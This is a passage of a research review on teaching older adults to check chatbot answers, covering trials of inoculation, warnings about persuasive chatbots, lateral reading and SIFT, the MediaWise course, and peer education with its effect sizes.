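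The 2025 experiments by Maertens and colleagues, with 11,759 people in total, compared a text, a game and a video over a month. The issue-based text warned people about a misleading petition that suggests scientists disagree about the cause of climate change. The game was Bad News, and the video was a 30-second version of the one about emotional language. Some participants received a booster, a short repeat of the training, after eight or nine days.

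| Format | Straight away (d) | After 8–9 days (d) | After 29 days (d) | After 29 days, with a booster (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No reliable effect | No reliable effect |
| Video about one technique | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text and the game had much larger effects than the video at first, but the researchers measured different outcomes for each. They scored the game by how little people trusted false posts, so some of its 0.78 effect may be general suspicion. Participants who read the text had only to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and the text had included a message about that consensus. Only the video's score accounted for how people judged both harmless and manipulative posts.

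The video's effect lasted surprisingly well, perhaps because everyone in that experiment was tested on rating posts immediately after watching it. In an earlier video experiment, where each person took only one test, the effect was no longer reliable after two weeks. Maertens and colleagues conclude that a test can itself work as a booster.

They also tested what a booster needs to contain. A month after the first video, the effect was largest (0.44) in the group whose booster video explained the technique again without alarming music or warnings. The effect was 0.25 with a booster that repeated the original video, 0.26 with one that warned people about manipulation without explaining it, and 0.23 with no booster. The warning-only video did not improve people's motivation to resist misinformation or their memory of the lesson. Across all three formats, how much people remembered of the training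 best predicted whether it still worked. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation through an Online Game Based on the Inoculation Theory* similarly found that knowledge of persuasion, but not a sense of threat, explained why a five-day game helped players recognise misinformation. That game's benefit had also gone by the follow-up.

The evidence for boosters is weaker for the other formats. Among people who had read the text, the booster group did better than those who had read it once, but the difference could have been due to chance. The five-minute booster for Bad News improved players' memory of the game but had no reliable effect on their judgements.

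If these effects depend on memory, they might fade faster in older learners, who on average find it harder to recall new material. A weekly course can help with this by starting each session with a short quiz on the last one. Maertens and colleagues' results suggest that the quiz should cover how to judge an answer, and that reminding learners how dangerous misinformation is would add little.

### Chatbots that set out to persuade

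A chatbot that a company or campaign has instructed to argue for one side resembles the manipulators that inoculation theory describes. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Before the conversation, some read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident while being inaccurate or one-sided, sometimes make honest mistakes, and may have instructions to persuade or manipulate.

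The warning cut the change in people's views by 48%. The absolute effect was small because the chatbots did not change views much even without the warning. In the first experiment, about housing policy, the warning reduced the shift by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale. In the second, which covered 15 political topics, the reduction was 3.2 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no significant further difference.

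The warning was not an inoculation by Leder and colleagues' definition, because people saw no weakened example. Its success suggests that a warning may be enough when the danger is persuasion. But every chatbot in these experiments was meant to change the person's mind, so the experiments cannot show whether warned people would also reject good advice from an honest chatbot. Warned people's general trust in AI fell by less than a point, which could be due to chance. That is mildly reassuring, though people's trust in AI poorly predicts whether they follow its advice. Orchinik and Rand call for research on how to reduce manipulation while preserving the benefits of accurate AI.

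*AI Watchdog* points out that most evidence on prebunking comes from static media, whereas a chatbot can mix helpful and manipulative replies in one conversation, and the user has to respond to each as it arrives.

### Chatbots that are simply wrong

Most of the errors that worry older people's families involve no attempt to persuade. A chatbot may wrongly tell the woman with the sore knee that she can safely add ibuprofen, in a calm, polite answer with no emotional language, scapegoating or false choice. A learner who had mastered all five of Roozenbeek and colleagues' videos would find nothing in that answer to object to.

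As with the imaginary Course A, training that only makes people more suspicious would do more harm with chatbots than in a headline experiment. Suppose an inoculation raised the untrained learner's c by 0.4 without changing her d′. She would then accept about 89% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones. In a test where half the answers are wrong, her good decisions would rise from 57.5 to about 61 per hundred, and the inoculation would look like a success. With only ten wrong answers per hundred, they would fall from 87.5 to about 84. If the inoculation instead raised her d′ by 0.3 and didn't change c, her good decisions in this second case would rise to about 89.

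Issue-based inoculation could still help with errors chatbots make repeatedly. If several models kept giving the same outdated pension age, a teacher could show the class that answer and correct it. But nobody can prepare a refutation for every question learners might ask.

For other errors, the teacher has to inoculate people against the general experience of receiving a confident invention. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* argues that learners need to see AI fail for themselves and that telling them it can fail is not enough, but it takes its support from research on other kinds of persuasion. A peer educator might put it to a class like this (the bus pass rules, the form and the library are made up):

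> "Most of what a chatbot tells you is right, and I use one every day, but now and then it makes something up, and the made-up answer looks just as good as the others. A man of 74 asked whether he had to renew his bus pass, and the chatbot told him to post Form BP7 to the council by 31 March or he'd lose it. There is no Form BP7, and the council's website says that passes renew automatically. The form number and date make it sound as if someone looked it up, but a chatbot can write those without checking anything. A woman asked what she needed for a library card, and the chatbot told her photo ID and a bill from the last three months. That answer was just as detailed, but I rang the library and it was correct. You can't tell a right answer from a wrong one by looking, so if a mistake could cost you money, harm your health or make you miss a deadline, it's best to check with the people in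 charge before you act. Let's try eight more, with more wrong ones than you'd normally get. I'll ask which you'd act on and which you'd check first, and after each one I'll tell you whether it was right."

The script keeps McGuire's weakened example, since the class sees a false answer where it can do no harm. It also keeps the warning, but in a milder form because there is no manipulator to resist, and this may make the warning less effective. Orchinik and Rand based their warning on the idea that people resist when they recognise an intention to persuade, and a chatbot that invents a form number has no such intention.

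The refutation changes most. In the supplement lesson, learners could reuse the argument against testimonials whenever they saw a new testimonial. Knowing that Form BP7 does not exist will not help them with the next invented answer, and a rule such as "distrust form numbers" would lead them to reject the many correct answers that contain form numbers. They can reuse the advice about when to check, but it protects them only if they can find and understand a reliable source, which the script does not teach.

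The library card and the practice with feedback come from the dispute over suspicion, not from McGuire. Without them, the script would be mostly a story about a chatbot's mistake, and it might affect learners in the same way as Course A. No experiment has tested a script like this with older adults. A fair trial would give learners new chatbot answers, most of them right, a week and a month later, and count how many right and wrong answers they accepted without checking.

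## Trials of lateral reading and media-literacy courses

Learners in the bus-pass lesson were taught which answers to check but not how to check them. One widely taught method is lateral reading, in which the reader leaves a page or claim to see what other sources say about it, instead of studying the page itself for signs of quality. Trials of courses that teach this skill have mostly been encouraging, and one involved older adults. But few researchers tested their learners again weeks later, and the trials used websites and news headlines, which differ in important ways from chatbot answers.

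### How fact-checkers read a website

In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten professional fact-checkers (aged 23 to 60), ten historians (39 to 69) and 25 Stanford students (18 or 19) judge live websites while thinking aloud.

One of the sites, minimumwage.com, carried an article arguing that higher wages would mean dearer food and fewer jobs. The site calls itself a project of the Employment Policies Institute, which describes itself as a non-profit research organisation. In fact, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, Berman and Company, created both, and neither website mentions it. One fact-checker saw through the site in a little over two minutes:

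1. She glanced at the article for six seconds and opened the "About" page, which named the institute.
2. She opened the institute's own website in a new tab, read its bland description of itself and decided that it was no help.
3. About half a minute after starting, she searched for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and chose an entry on SourceWatch, a reference site, which called the institute one of several front groups created by a PR firm.
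4. The entry quoted a New York Times reporter who had visited the institute and seen no sign that it had an office. She followed the reference to a radio story and searched the text for the institute's name to confirm this.
5. Only then did she go back to the original article.

All ten fact-checkers traced the site to the PR firm, in an average of 3 minutes 25 seconds. Six of the historians also traced it, in an average of six minutes, as did 40% of the students, who took about seven minutes.

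In another task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members, with the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 members that opposes adoption by same-sex couples. Every fact-checker judged the Academy more reliable. Half the historians could not choose between them, and 60% of the students preferred the College. Seven historians took the list of references under the College's article as a mark of quality. Someone who sees links under a chatbot's answer but opens none of them can be falsely reassured in the same way.

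Wineburg and McGrew chose websites that hide who is behind them, so their results exaggerate how much lateral reading would help on an ordinary page. The results also show that knowing the method isn't enough. One historian tried to look into minimumwage.com but typed the name as separate words, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. The students did worst, so growing up with computers didn't help much.

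Checking can also show that a source is good even though it looks unreliable. A lesson plan in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, has pupils look at the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a plain design, a ".com" address and red buttons asking for money. When they search elsewhere, they learn that GiveWell, an organisation that rates charities, considers the charity highly cost-effective. They then read a health post by a doctor with 280,000 followers and learn that US regulators have repeatedly warned him about his medical claims.

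### The MediaWise trial with older adults

MediaWise for Seniors is an online course from the Poynter Institute, a US journalism organisation. It takes about an hour, and people work through its videos, exercises and quizzes alone. The course covers lateral reading and reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture has appeared. Its presenters include broadcasters such as Christiane Amanpour, so it is not peer education.

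Moore and Hancock (2022), in *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience*, surveyed 143 people, average age 67, before and after they took a digital media literacy course in the autumn of 2020. A control group of 238 people, average age 64, answered both surveys without taking the course. Each survey contained three true and three false headlines, and the second used new ones.

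| People who took the course | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All headlines judged correctly | 64% | 85% |
| True headlines judged correctly | 52% | 88% |
| False headlines judged correctly | 75% | 82% |
| Headlines they said they had looked up | 4% | 71% |

The control group's accuracy barely changed, from 55% to 57%, and they looked up almost nothing in either survey.

Most of the improvement came from learners believing more of the true headlines. They became much better at telling true headlines from false ones (discrimination, d′, rose from about 0.72 to 2.09) and slightly more willing to believe what they read (response bias, c, moved from +0.31 to −0.13). This is the opposite of what happened to learners in the imaginary Course A, and it is the best evidence so far that teaching older people to check what they read need not make them distrust everything.

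It is less clear that the participants became better at judging headlines. They looked up far more of them after the course, and that alone might explain the gain. All 12 headlines came from material that Snopes, a fact-checking website, had already investigated, so anyone who pasted one into a search engine had a good chance of finding the verdict. *Althea* (2026), which tests an AI tool for checking claims, reports a similar limitation, since nearly every claim in one of its experiments had an authoritative answer online. There is no published verdict to find when a chatbot answers one person's question about her tablets.

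The people who took the course in Moore and Hancock's study signed up themselves instead of being assigned at random, so they may have been keener to learn than the controls. To allow for this, the researchers showed the control group an advertisement for the course and repeated the analysis using only the 80 people who said they would be interested. The results were similar. This reduces the concern, but expressing interest in a course takes less effort than finishing one. Poynter (2020) reports that 2,422 people took the free course, so the 143 who completed both surveys were about 6% of them and may have been the most enthusiastic.

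Participants took the second survey immediately after the course, when the advice to look things up was still fresh. Some may have checked headlines, or said they had, because they knew they were expected to. A smaller concern is that Facebook funded the course and a donation from Poynter to the Stanford laboratory paid for part of the evaluation, though Poynter says the donation did not depend on the results.

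Even if the gain is entirely real, it may not carry over to chatbots, because people approach news and chatbots differently. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants and found that people are better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news (d = 0.32). The MediaWise learners showed this pattern at the start, believing only about half of the true headlines, so they could improve a lot by accepting more of them. The chatbot users in Shaw and Nave's experiments accepted nearly all the right advice and most of the wrong advice, so they could improve only by rejecting more wrong advice. The MediaWise learners improved least at rejecting false headlines, by seven percentage points.

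### Whether the benefits last

The effects of prebunking often fade within weeks, and lateral reading skills could fade too if learners stop using them. The longer courses have taken place in schools and colleges. Wineburg and colleagues tested their lessons in a trial with about 500 high-school pupils in a midwestern US city, half of whom had their usual government classes instead. Andrews (2022), in *It doesn’t take long to learn how to spot misinformation online*, reports that pupils who took the six 50-minute lessons doubled their scores on a test of spotting dubious websites by the end of the semester. They still earned only half the available points.

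*Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* (Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) compared 136 students who learned lateral reading in a civics course with 94 who took the ordinary course from the same instructors. About two weeks after their last practice, the trained students were more likely to read laterally and to judge sources correctly. Those who attempted more of the online homework were more likely to improve. Brodsky and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether the improvement lasts.

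Trials with the general public have used much shorter lessons. In 2020, Guess, Lerner and colleagues published a test, conducted in the United States and India, of brief tips for spotting false news. *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022) notes that the benefit was still measurable several weeks later in the American sample but not in the Indian one. In Germany, *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* randomly assigned a nationally representative sample of 2,666 adults to learn how to check a news outlet, how to check a claim, or neither. Both lessons produced small improvements, some of which could have been due to chance. After two weeks, the groups did not reliably differ.

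The most durable results come from Hungary, where Orosz, Paskuj and colleagues (2023), in *A prosocial fake news intervention with durable effects*, asked young adults to write to relatives with weaker digital skills and explain six ways of recognising fake news. A second Hungarian trial, *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family*, used an exercise of about ten minutes with 801 young adults.

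| Trial | Learners | Time of the later test | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Hancock | Average age 67 | None | Unknown |
| Wineburg and colleagues | High-school pupils | None after the end of the semester | Unknown |
| Brodsky and colleagues | College students, mostly under 25 | About two weeks after the last practice | More lateral reading and more correct judgements than controls |
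| Guess, Lerner and colleagues, United States | Adults | Several weeks | A measurable benefit |
| Guess, Lerner and colleagues, India | Adults | Several weeks | No measurable benefit |
| German trial | Adults of all ages | Two weeks | No reliable difference from controls |
| Orosz and colleagues | Young adults | Four weeks | d = 0.22, down from 0.32 |
| Second Hungarian trial | Young adults | Four weeks | Better at telling false news from real news than controls |

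None of the delayed results is specific to older adults. The American and German samples probably included people over 60, but an average for all adults doesn't show how much a 75-year-old remembers. Retesting older people is feasible. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), a study of online fraud rather than lateral reading, brought 84 older adults back to a community centre after about a month for a ten-minute session. Each received a gift worth about two dollars.

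In the German trial, all the groups did better at the follow-up than before, including people who had no lesson. The controls may therefore have caught up through practice with the test, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that people forgot their lesson. In two other trials, the benefit seems more likely to have faded. In *Rhyme or reason*, Dobber, Strikovic and Tulin (2026) tested a rule they had designed to be easy to remember. It beat both a traditional lesson and no lesson, but only in the immediate test. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that training made people less willing to share faked images, but that the effect had disappeared two weeks later.

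Repeated sessions probably help. *Media literacy interventions improve resilience to misinformation*, a meta-analysis of 49 experiments with 81,155 people, found larger effects from courses with several sessions than from single lessons. The Hungarian exercise suggests that people may also remember advice better when they have had to explain it to someone else, although neither trial isolated that cause. If explaining does help, a peer educator may retain more of a course than the people she teaches.

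### Courses that failed or lowered belief in true information

Courses also differ widely in how well they work. Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner (2025), in *Judging a text by its author*, combined 64 studies of teaching people to assess sources. The average effect was moderate (g = 0.42, where g is a version of d adjusted for small samples), and lateral reading had the largest effects of the four approaches compared. But they estimated that the effect in a new study could fall anywhere from −0.33 to 1.17. If effects follow a bell curve, about one course in seven would leave its learners worse at assessing sources than if they had not attended. Fendt and colleagues found no sign that results depended on the learners' age, though much of this teaching takes place in schools and universities.

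In Badrinathan's 2021 field experiment in the Indian state of Bihar, which involved more than 1,200 people, about an hour of in-person teaching did not, on average, make participants better at identifying false stories. Supporters of the ruling party became worse at recognising false stories that suited their side. These results give reason to doubt that a face-to-face lesson necessarily works better than a web page. However, the researchers had gone to people's homes to find participants, whereas the MediaWise learners had signed up for a course, so the difference in results may be due as much to motivation as to teaching. An organiser who recruits volunteers at a library should expect better results than one who persuades reluctant residents of a care home to attend.

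A course can also achieve its stated aim and still do harm, as the imaginary Course A did when most answers were right. In experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, Hoes and colleagues (2024) found that media-literacy tips reduced belief in both false and true information. Moore and Hancock say that the tips Guess, Lerner and colleagues tested made people more likely to call both false and true news false. *Pilot Study Suggests Online Media Literacy Programming Reduces Belief in False News* (2021) found that people in Indonesia who had seen a media-literacy campaign were better at identifying a hoax but no better at recognising real news.

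The German trial found no sign of such damage. Lateral reading lowered trust in untrustworthy sources on average, while searching for other coverage of a claim raised trust in trustworthy ones. Together with the MediaWise results, this suggests that people keep their trust in good information when a course shows them how to confirm it, but lose some of that trust when the course mainly lists the signs of a fake. The trials differ in too many other ways to confirm this, but they add to the case for practising on right answers as well as wrong ones.

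### Checking one chatbot answer

*Can You Tell Me?* (2026) describes SIFT, a popular four-step version of lateral reading: stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. The second step helps little with a chatbot's answer, because the answer has no author and reading about the company that built the chatbot won't show whether a particular answer is right. The other steps still work, in a slightly different order.

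Suppose the woman with the sore knee asks whether she can take ibuprofen, and the chatbot replies:

> "Yes, ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets as long as you follow the dose on the packet. It eases knee pain by reducing inflammation. Take it with food to protect your stomach."

Underneath is a link to a page from the Healthy Joints Centre (both the answer and the centre are made up).

She first picks out the claim that could hurt her if it were wrong, which is that ibuprofen is safe with her tablets. The answer makes other claims, but if ibuprofen did little for her knee, she would lose only the price of a packet. She turns the safety claim into a question and adds the name of her prescription drug, which the chatbot never asked for: "Can I take ibuprofen with ramipril?"

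Next she opens the link. The page exists and explains how ibuprofen relieves joint pain, but it doesn't mention blood pressure, so it doesn't support the chatbot's claim. She could not have known this without opening the page.

If the page had supported the claim, she would have needed to know who was behind it. The fact-checkers' method applies unchanged here because she now has a website she can leave to see what other sources say about it. Education Week (2023) gives a health example, the International Life Sciences Institute, which presents itself as a scientific non-profit. A visitor could read its whole website without learning that the confectionery maker Mars had cut ties with it over "advocacy-led studies".

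Her third step is to find an independent source. She should not paste the chatbot's sentence into a search engine. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) reports that people who searched with a misleading article's own words, especially its headline, tended to get poorer results and to believe the article more. Searching for "ibuprofen is safe with blood pressure tablets" might similarly bring up pages with the same claim, so the names of the two medicines would make a more neutral search. Teaching people to search this way may be hard, though, since the search tips in those experiments had little effect.

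She could avoid the problem by going straight to a source she already trusts. *An integrative systematic review on interventions to improve layperson's ability* (Mohamed, Kittle and colleagues, 2024) found 12 programmes that taught people to judge online health information. Three were for older adults, and two of those taught them to use MedlinePlus, the US government's health website for the public. This is easier for a learner than assessing a new website each time. She could also read the leaflet in the ibuprofen box, which tells people with high blood pressure to ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking the drug.

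The leaflet contradicts the chatbot's plain "yes", so she doesn't take the ibuprofen and rings her pharmacist, who can consider her other medicines too. She has shown that the chatbot's answer left out a condition that applies to her, but not that ibuprofen would harm her.

If the chatbot had told her to speak to a pharmacist first, the same check would have confirmed its advice, and she should have followed it. If she had found nothing either way, the answer would have been unconfirmed but not necessarily wrong, and she should still have asked the pharmacist. Someone with an emergency such as chest pain should call an ambulance instead of comparing sources.

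### When the search page has an AI answer too

If the woman uses a search engine, an AI summary may appear above the results and give the same answer as the chatbot. She might think she has found a second source, when both answers could have come from the same web page, or from no page at all. She can use the summary to find a source to open, but not as the independent source itself.

Many people will stop at the AI summary. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared readers whose search page included AI answers with readers who saw only ordinary results. Searches led straight to an article 52.9% of the time without AI answers and 46.4% of the time with them (32.1% from the ordinary results and 14.3% from the AI answer's citations). Readers who saw AI answers were also about twice as likely to search again. A second search is useful if it leads to a better source, but it may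 only produce another summary.

A class could practise click restraint, the fact-checkers' habit of scanning the whole page of search results before clicking on anything. For a medical question, that means scrolling past the summary and any advertisements to find a result from a health service, regulator or hospital.

### Time, and checking as a routine

Nobody will do all this for every answer. Suppose a check takes five minutes and always works. If ten answers in a hundred are wrong, checking all hundred takes more than eight hours, or 50 minutes for each error found. If only three are wrong, each error takes nearly three hours to find. It is reasonable to spend 50 minutes to avoid a harmful combination of medicines, but not to avoid a bad soup recipe. When one official page has the answer, as with a bus timetable, it is quicker to go straight to that page than to ask a chatbot and check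 its answer.

Learners therefore need a way to choose what to check. Their own suspicion is a poor guide because a wrong answer can look as good as a right one. *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) proposes treating checking as a routine that people can follow however much they trust a chatbot. In a survey of 153 chatbot users, 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it, and those who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say so (r = 0.01).

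That survey is weak evidence about older people because more than half of the respondents were aged 18 to 24 and most were students. It also measured each attitude with a single question and relied on what people said they did. Brodsky and colleagues warn that students' accounts of how they evaluate information often don't match their behaviour. When Yazan and colleagues recorded which pages people opened, those who trusted chatbots more checked less. But Pyae's proposal doesn't depend on the survey being right. If trusting people do tend to skip checks, they have a greater need for a routine they follow even when they feel no doubt.

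The idea also suits a class of people with very different attitudes to AI. Those who enjoy using a chatbot can check its advice about their medication without feeling that they have been naive, and those who think chatbots are a scam can use the same routine to find out when one is right. Learners could check every answer about medicines, money or deadlines and skip the routine for other topics. Pyae's respondents already made similar distinctions, as 68% said they always checked facts while 37% said they always checked creative ideas.

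*Moving Beyond Willpower* (2026), written for academic librarians, criticizes lateral reading and SIFT for depending on people to overcome their habits just when something has caught their attention. It recommends helping students rearrange their sources of information so that they see better material first. In a course for older people, the teacher could set aside ten minutes for learners to bookmark a health website and their pension provider on their own devices, and to save their pharmacist's number in their phones.

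## Trials of teaching by peers

Professional broadcasters taught the MediaWise learners by video, so the results cannot show what would happen in a class run by a peer, such as a retired neighbour with some training. Topping (2022), in *Peer Education and Peer Counselling for Health and Well-Being*, examined 58 earlier reviews of peer education for young people and adults, and of peer counselling, in which one person helps another work through a problem. He found the two hard to tell apart in practice. Most of the trials concern health, especially HIV. Few studies have looked at older people teaching digital skills to other older people, and those studies are very small.

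### Why an older teacher might help or harm

People may find advice more credible when it comes from someone who has had the same trouble. Topping argues that peers can speak to each other in their own language, without sounding like an authority. He adds that helpers lose this advantage if they differ too much from the people they help. A 72-year-old who once missed a deadline because of a chatbot's mistake might be better than a 25-year-old at persuading a class to check dates.

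A peer also shows learners that someone like them can do it. Barras, Neuhaus and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of Peer-Led Wellbeing Interventions in Retirement Living*, trace this idea to social cognitive theory, which holds that people are more likely to join in when they can realistically compare themselves with the leader. The most direct test is a Chinese study by Ma and others, summarised by Wale, Everitt and colleagues (2025) in *Effectiveness of Interventions for Addressing Digital Exclusion in Older Adults*. In that study, 59 people aged 60 and over watched video tutorials in which a child, a young adult or an older adult demonstrated the technology. Viewers became more confident that they could use the technology whichever video they saw, but the older adult raised their confidence most. The study did not measure whether they could actually use it.

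Older teachers may also be more patient. Pizzul, Sala and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the impact of a peer-education digital literacy course*, cite concerns that young teachers lack patience and misunderstand older learners' needs, and that some older people hesitate to learn from them. ELM Magazine describes workshops in Melbourne whose participants had asked their families for help with technology, received patronising remarks, and turned instead to people in their own circles whom they saw as experts. *A Multilevel Model of Older Adults’ Appropriation of ICT* suggests that a peer who understands how people see their own ageing can especially help those who think they are too frail to learn.

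Finally, a peer may still be around after the course ends. Learners need help most when they are at home with a chatbot's answer about their tablets, and a peer who lives down the corridor can look at it with them that afternoon. Learners could then keep getting some of the feedback that usually stops when a class ends, provided the peer can find the right answer.

Peer educators may lack some of the skills needed to teach a chatbot course. *Who Teaches Older Adults?* (Martínez-Alcalá, Cabero-Almenara and Rosales-Lagarde, 2026) compared 107 people in Mexico and Spain who teach digital skills to older adults. The peer educators had lower digital competence than the young students and the young specialists in ageing. They were weakest in security and in managing information, and a chatbot course depends heavily on managing information. A teacher who believes that an answer with a link under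 it must be right can pass that mistake on to ten learners at once, and her credibility will make it harder to correct.

The quality of teaching also varies. Topping calls peer education "inherently difficult to quality control", because much of it happens unobserved. In one review of support for breast cancer patients, unmoderated peer groups and online schemes that did not train peers had no effect or a negative one. A national assessment of HIV programmes in Vietnam found that peer educators rarely received training.

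Even a well-informed peer teacher can cause a problem if learners ask her whether the chatbot is right instead of checking for themselves. The health workers in India said they would follow almost every wrong answer from a chatbot that sounded like a friend, and a real friend may be even more persuasive. A learner who asks her neighbour about ibuprofen instead of a pharmacist has only replaced one unchecked source with another. The neighbour could avoid this by opening the pharmacy leaflet with her and letting her find the answer.

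### How to read the effect sizes from health

Topping's overall conclusion is favourable. Early reviews found that hardly anyone had evaluated peer education, later ones found that it improved knowledge but not behaviour, and the most recent found that it improved both. His numbers need more care because he uses "ES" (effect size) for several different kinds of measurement.

For example, he gives an ES of 0.64 for HIV infection. This is an odds ratio from *Peer education for HIV prevention among high-risk groups* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 60 articles covering 96,484 people. It means the odds of infection were 36% lower with peer education, with a margin of error from 13% to 53%. If 0.64 were misread as a standardised difference (d), it would be a fairly large benefit.

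An odds ratio of 1 means no effect. A ratio below 1 favours peer education when the outcome is infection, but counts against it when the outcome is condom use. Multiplying the natural logarithm of an odds ratio by 0.55 (√3 ÷ π) converts it roughly to d, so that it can be compared with the other effects in this field. The last column of the table omits the sign because every result favoured peer education.

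| Outcome in He and colleagues' analysis | Odds ratio | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Taking an HIV test | 3.19 | 0.64 |
| Using condoms | 2.66 | 0.54 |
| Sharing injecting equipment | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| HIV infection | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Unprotected sex | 0.82 | 0.11 |

The effect on HIV infection is therefore about 0.25, well under half of what a reader would assume from "ES 0.64". The second and last rows are also hard to reconcile, because people who use condoms much more should have much less unprotected sex. Different studies measured the two outcomes in different ways, but the gap is still a reason not to rely too heavily on self-reported behaviour.

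Topping's averages are more misleading than the individual figures. He averages 11 ratios from HIV reviews to get 1.94. A programme that halved the odds of sharing needles lowers that average, and one that ended sharing altogether would count as zero. His average of 1.18 for general programmes is the midpoint between −0.50 and 2.86, the lowest and highest results in a review of 25 randomised trials, although he reports that the review found small to medium effects.

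Even when read correctly, the HIV results are a poor guide to how well a chatbot course would work. He et al. note that peers can reach people who have little contact with health services, an advantage that matters less in a library class. Peer educators in Vietnam also handed out condoms and sometimes clean needles, so the supplies may account for part of any change in behaviour.

### Knowledge, behaviour and the choice of comparison

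Peer education seems to improve knowledge more easily than it changes behaviour. *The effect of HIV educational interventions on HIV-related knowledge*, a meta-analysis of trials in sub-Saharan Africa, covers several kinds of teaching, and peer education was prominent among the successful ones. People who received the teaching had 4.35 times the odds of knowing that sharp objects can transmit HIV and 5.86 times the odds of knowing about sexual transmission. These odds ratios are equivalent to d values of roughly 0.8 and 1.0, larger than any effect on behaviour in the table above. Topping also describes a review of 13 articles on young people's sexual health, in which most programmes improved knowledge, attitudes and intentions but had almost no overall effect on behaviour.

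Whether peers teach groups or individuals may matter. In a review of 116 randomised trials that Topping summarises, results showing no effect outnumbered positive ones. Peer-led groups commonly improved knowledge and attitudes, while one-to-one support influenced behaviour. The groups and pairs may have dealt with different problems, so this was not a direct comparison. But it suggests that a lecture to 20 people might teach them that chatbots make mistakes without getting any of them to check an answer. A peer educator might achieve more by sitting with each learner for ten minutes while they check one.

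Much also depends on what the researchers compared peers with. If one group gets a peer-taught course and the other gets nothing, any benefit could come from the lessons, the company or the teacher's being a peer. Only a comparison with another kind of teacher can show whether the peer made a difference. Topping's review includes both kinds of comparison:

| Problem | What peers were compared with | Result |
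|---|---|---|
| Depression | Usual care | Fewer symptoms with peers (0.59) |
| Depression | Group cognitive behavioural therapy | No reliable difference (0.10) |
| Drug use among school pupils | Programmes led by adults | Better results with peers (0.24) |
| Type 2 diabetes | Traditional diabetes education | Significantly better blood sugar in two of six studies |
| Health of Iranian adolescents | Teachers, health staff, lectures and leaflets | Peers did as well or better; only doctors did better than peers |

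Peers compare well with professionals here, and matching them would be a good result if it let many more people take a course. Peer teaching might not be cheap, though. Topping points out that someone has to pay for training, supervision and monitoring.

The school results may not apply to older people. In the drug-prevention review, booster sessions improved the results of pupil-led programmes but worsened those of teacher-led ones. Teenagers may resent hearing an adult repeat a warning about drugs, but a 75-year-old has less reason to resent a younger person explaining how to check a pension date.

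### Peer programmes for older adults

*Results from a mixed methods randomized controlled trial* (Joo, 2024) describes the trial that best separates the effect of a peer from the effect of company. The trial randomly assigned 149 people with depression, whose average age was 70, to either support from a trained older peer or social contact with someone who was not a peer. The peer group had eight weekly telephone meetings of 45 to 60 minutes. The peer coaches were aged 51 to 70, completed 20 hours of training and attended weekly supervision, according to *Exploring the Mediating Role of Working Alliance in a Peer Support Intervention*.

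Depression symptoms fell by an average of 2.54 points in both groups, on a scale from 0 to 27, and the improvement was still present after 12 months. In interviews, people who had talked to peers described learning ways of coping and changing what they did, while the others did not. Joo concludes that peer support may work differently from ordinary company, and that peers might need more structured material to reduce depression further.

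Peer support may still have helped, despite the equal scores. Everyone received some regular contact, so the trial can't show how much symptoms would have fallen without any. *A mixed methods effectiveness study of a peer support intervention* (Joo, Xie and colleagues, 2024) also reports on a trial held during the COVID-19 pandemic, when any friendly conversation may have helped more than usual. But the result is evidence against the idea that a teacher's age and background are enough on their own. This is a reason to give peer educators a detailed lesson plan for a chatbot course.

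Results were less encouraging in *Peer-to-Peer Support and Changes in Health and Well-being in Older Adults*, which followed 448 people for a year and compared peer support with standard community services. Mental and physical health improved in the peer support group, but not reliably more than in the other group, and anxiety rose relative to the other group. The study did not assign people to the groups at random, so those who received peer support may have differed from the start.

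Barras and colleagues looked for peer-led programmes in retirement communities and found six, with 4,809 participants whose average age ranged from 72 to 83 across studies. Most aimed to increase residents' physical activity. In two of the four trials designed to assign whole communities at random, residents became more active than those in the control group. In a third, the difference could have been due to chance, and in the fourth, the researchers did not report a comparison between the groups. Physical health improved less consistently than behaviour. Barras and colleagues described the results one by one instead of calculating an average effect.

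These trials have serious weaknesses. Barras and colleagues judged three of the four to be at high risk of bias. The fourth used staff nurses and carers as its "peer" leaders, so it was not a trial of peer education as defined here. One of the other three could not recruit enough residents as leaders and abandoned its randomised design. Organisers planning a large peer-taught course should find out early how many older people are willing to teach it.

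### Digital courses taught by older people

Pizzul and colleagues searched 18 academic databases for studies of older people teaching digital skills to their peers. Of the 393 publications they found, four discussed such courses in any detail. One course had six participants and another had 16. A third, by Woodward and colleagues, had 19 participants and 20 meetings. In questionnaires before, during and after that course, participants rated their own computer skills. The researchers also measured loneliness, social support, quality of life and symptoms of depression. None of these measures would show whether a participant could recognise a wrong answer. Pizzul and Caliandro (2026), in *Supporting Older Adults in the Digital Health Era*, still describe peer learning of digital skills as underexplored.

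ALL DIGITAL's *Empowering older people for the digital world* (2021) describes ICTskills4All as a European project, coordinated by the University of Porto, for older people with few or no digital skills. The project compared teaching by peers, an intergenerational course and online learning. Wale and colleagues report results for 39 people aged 55 and over across the three groups. The scores below are medians for information and digital literacy.

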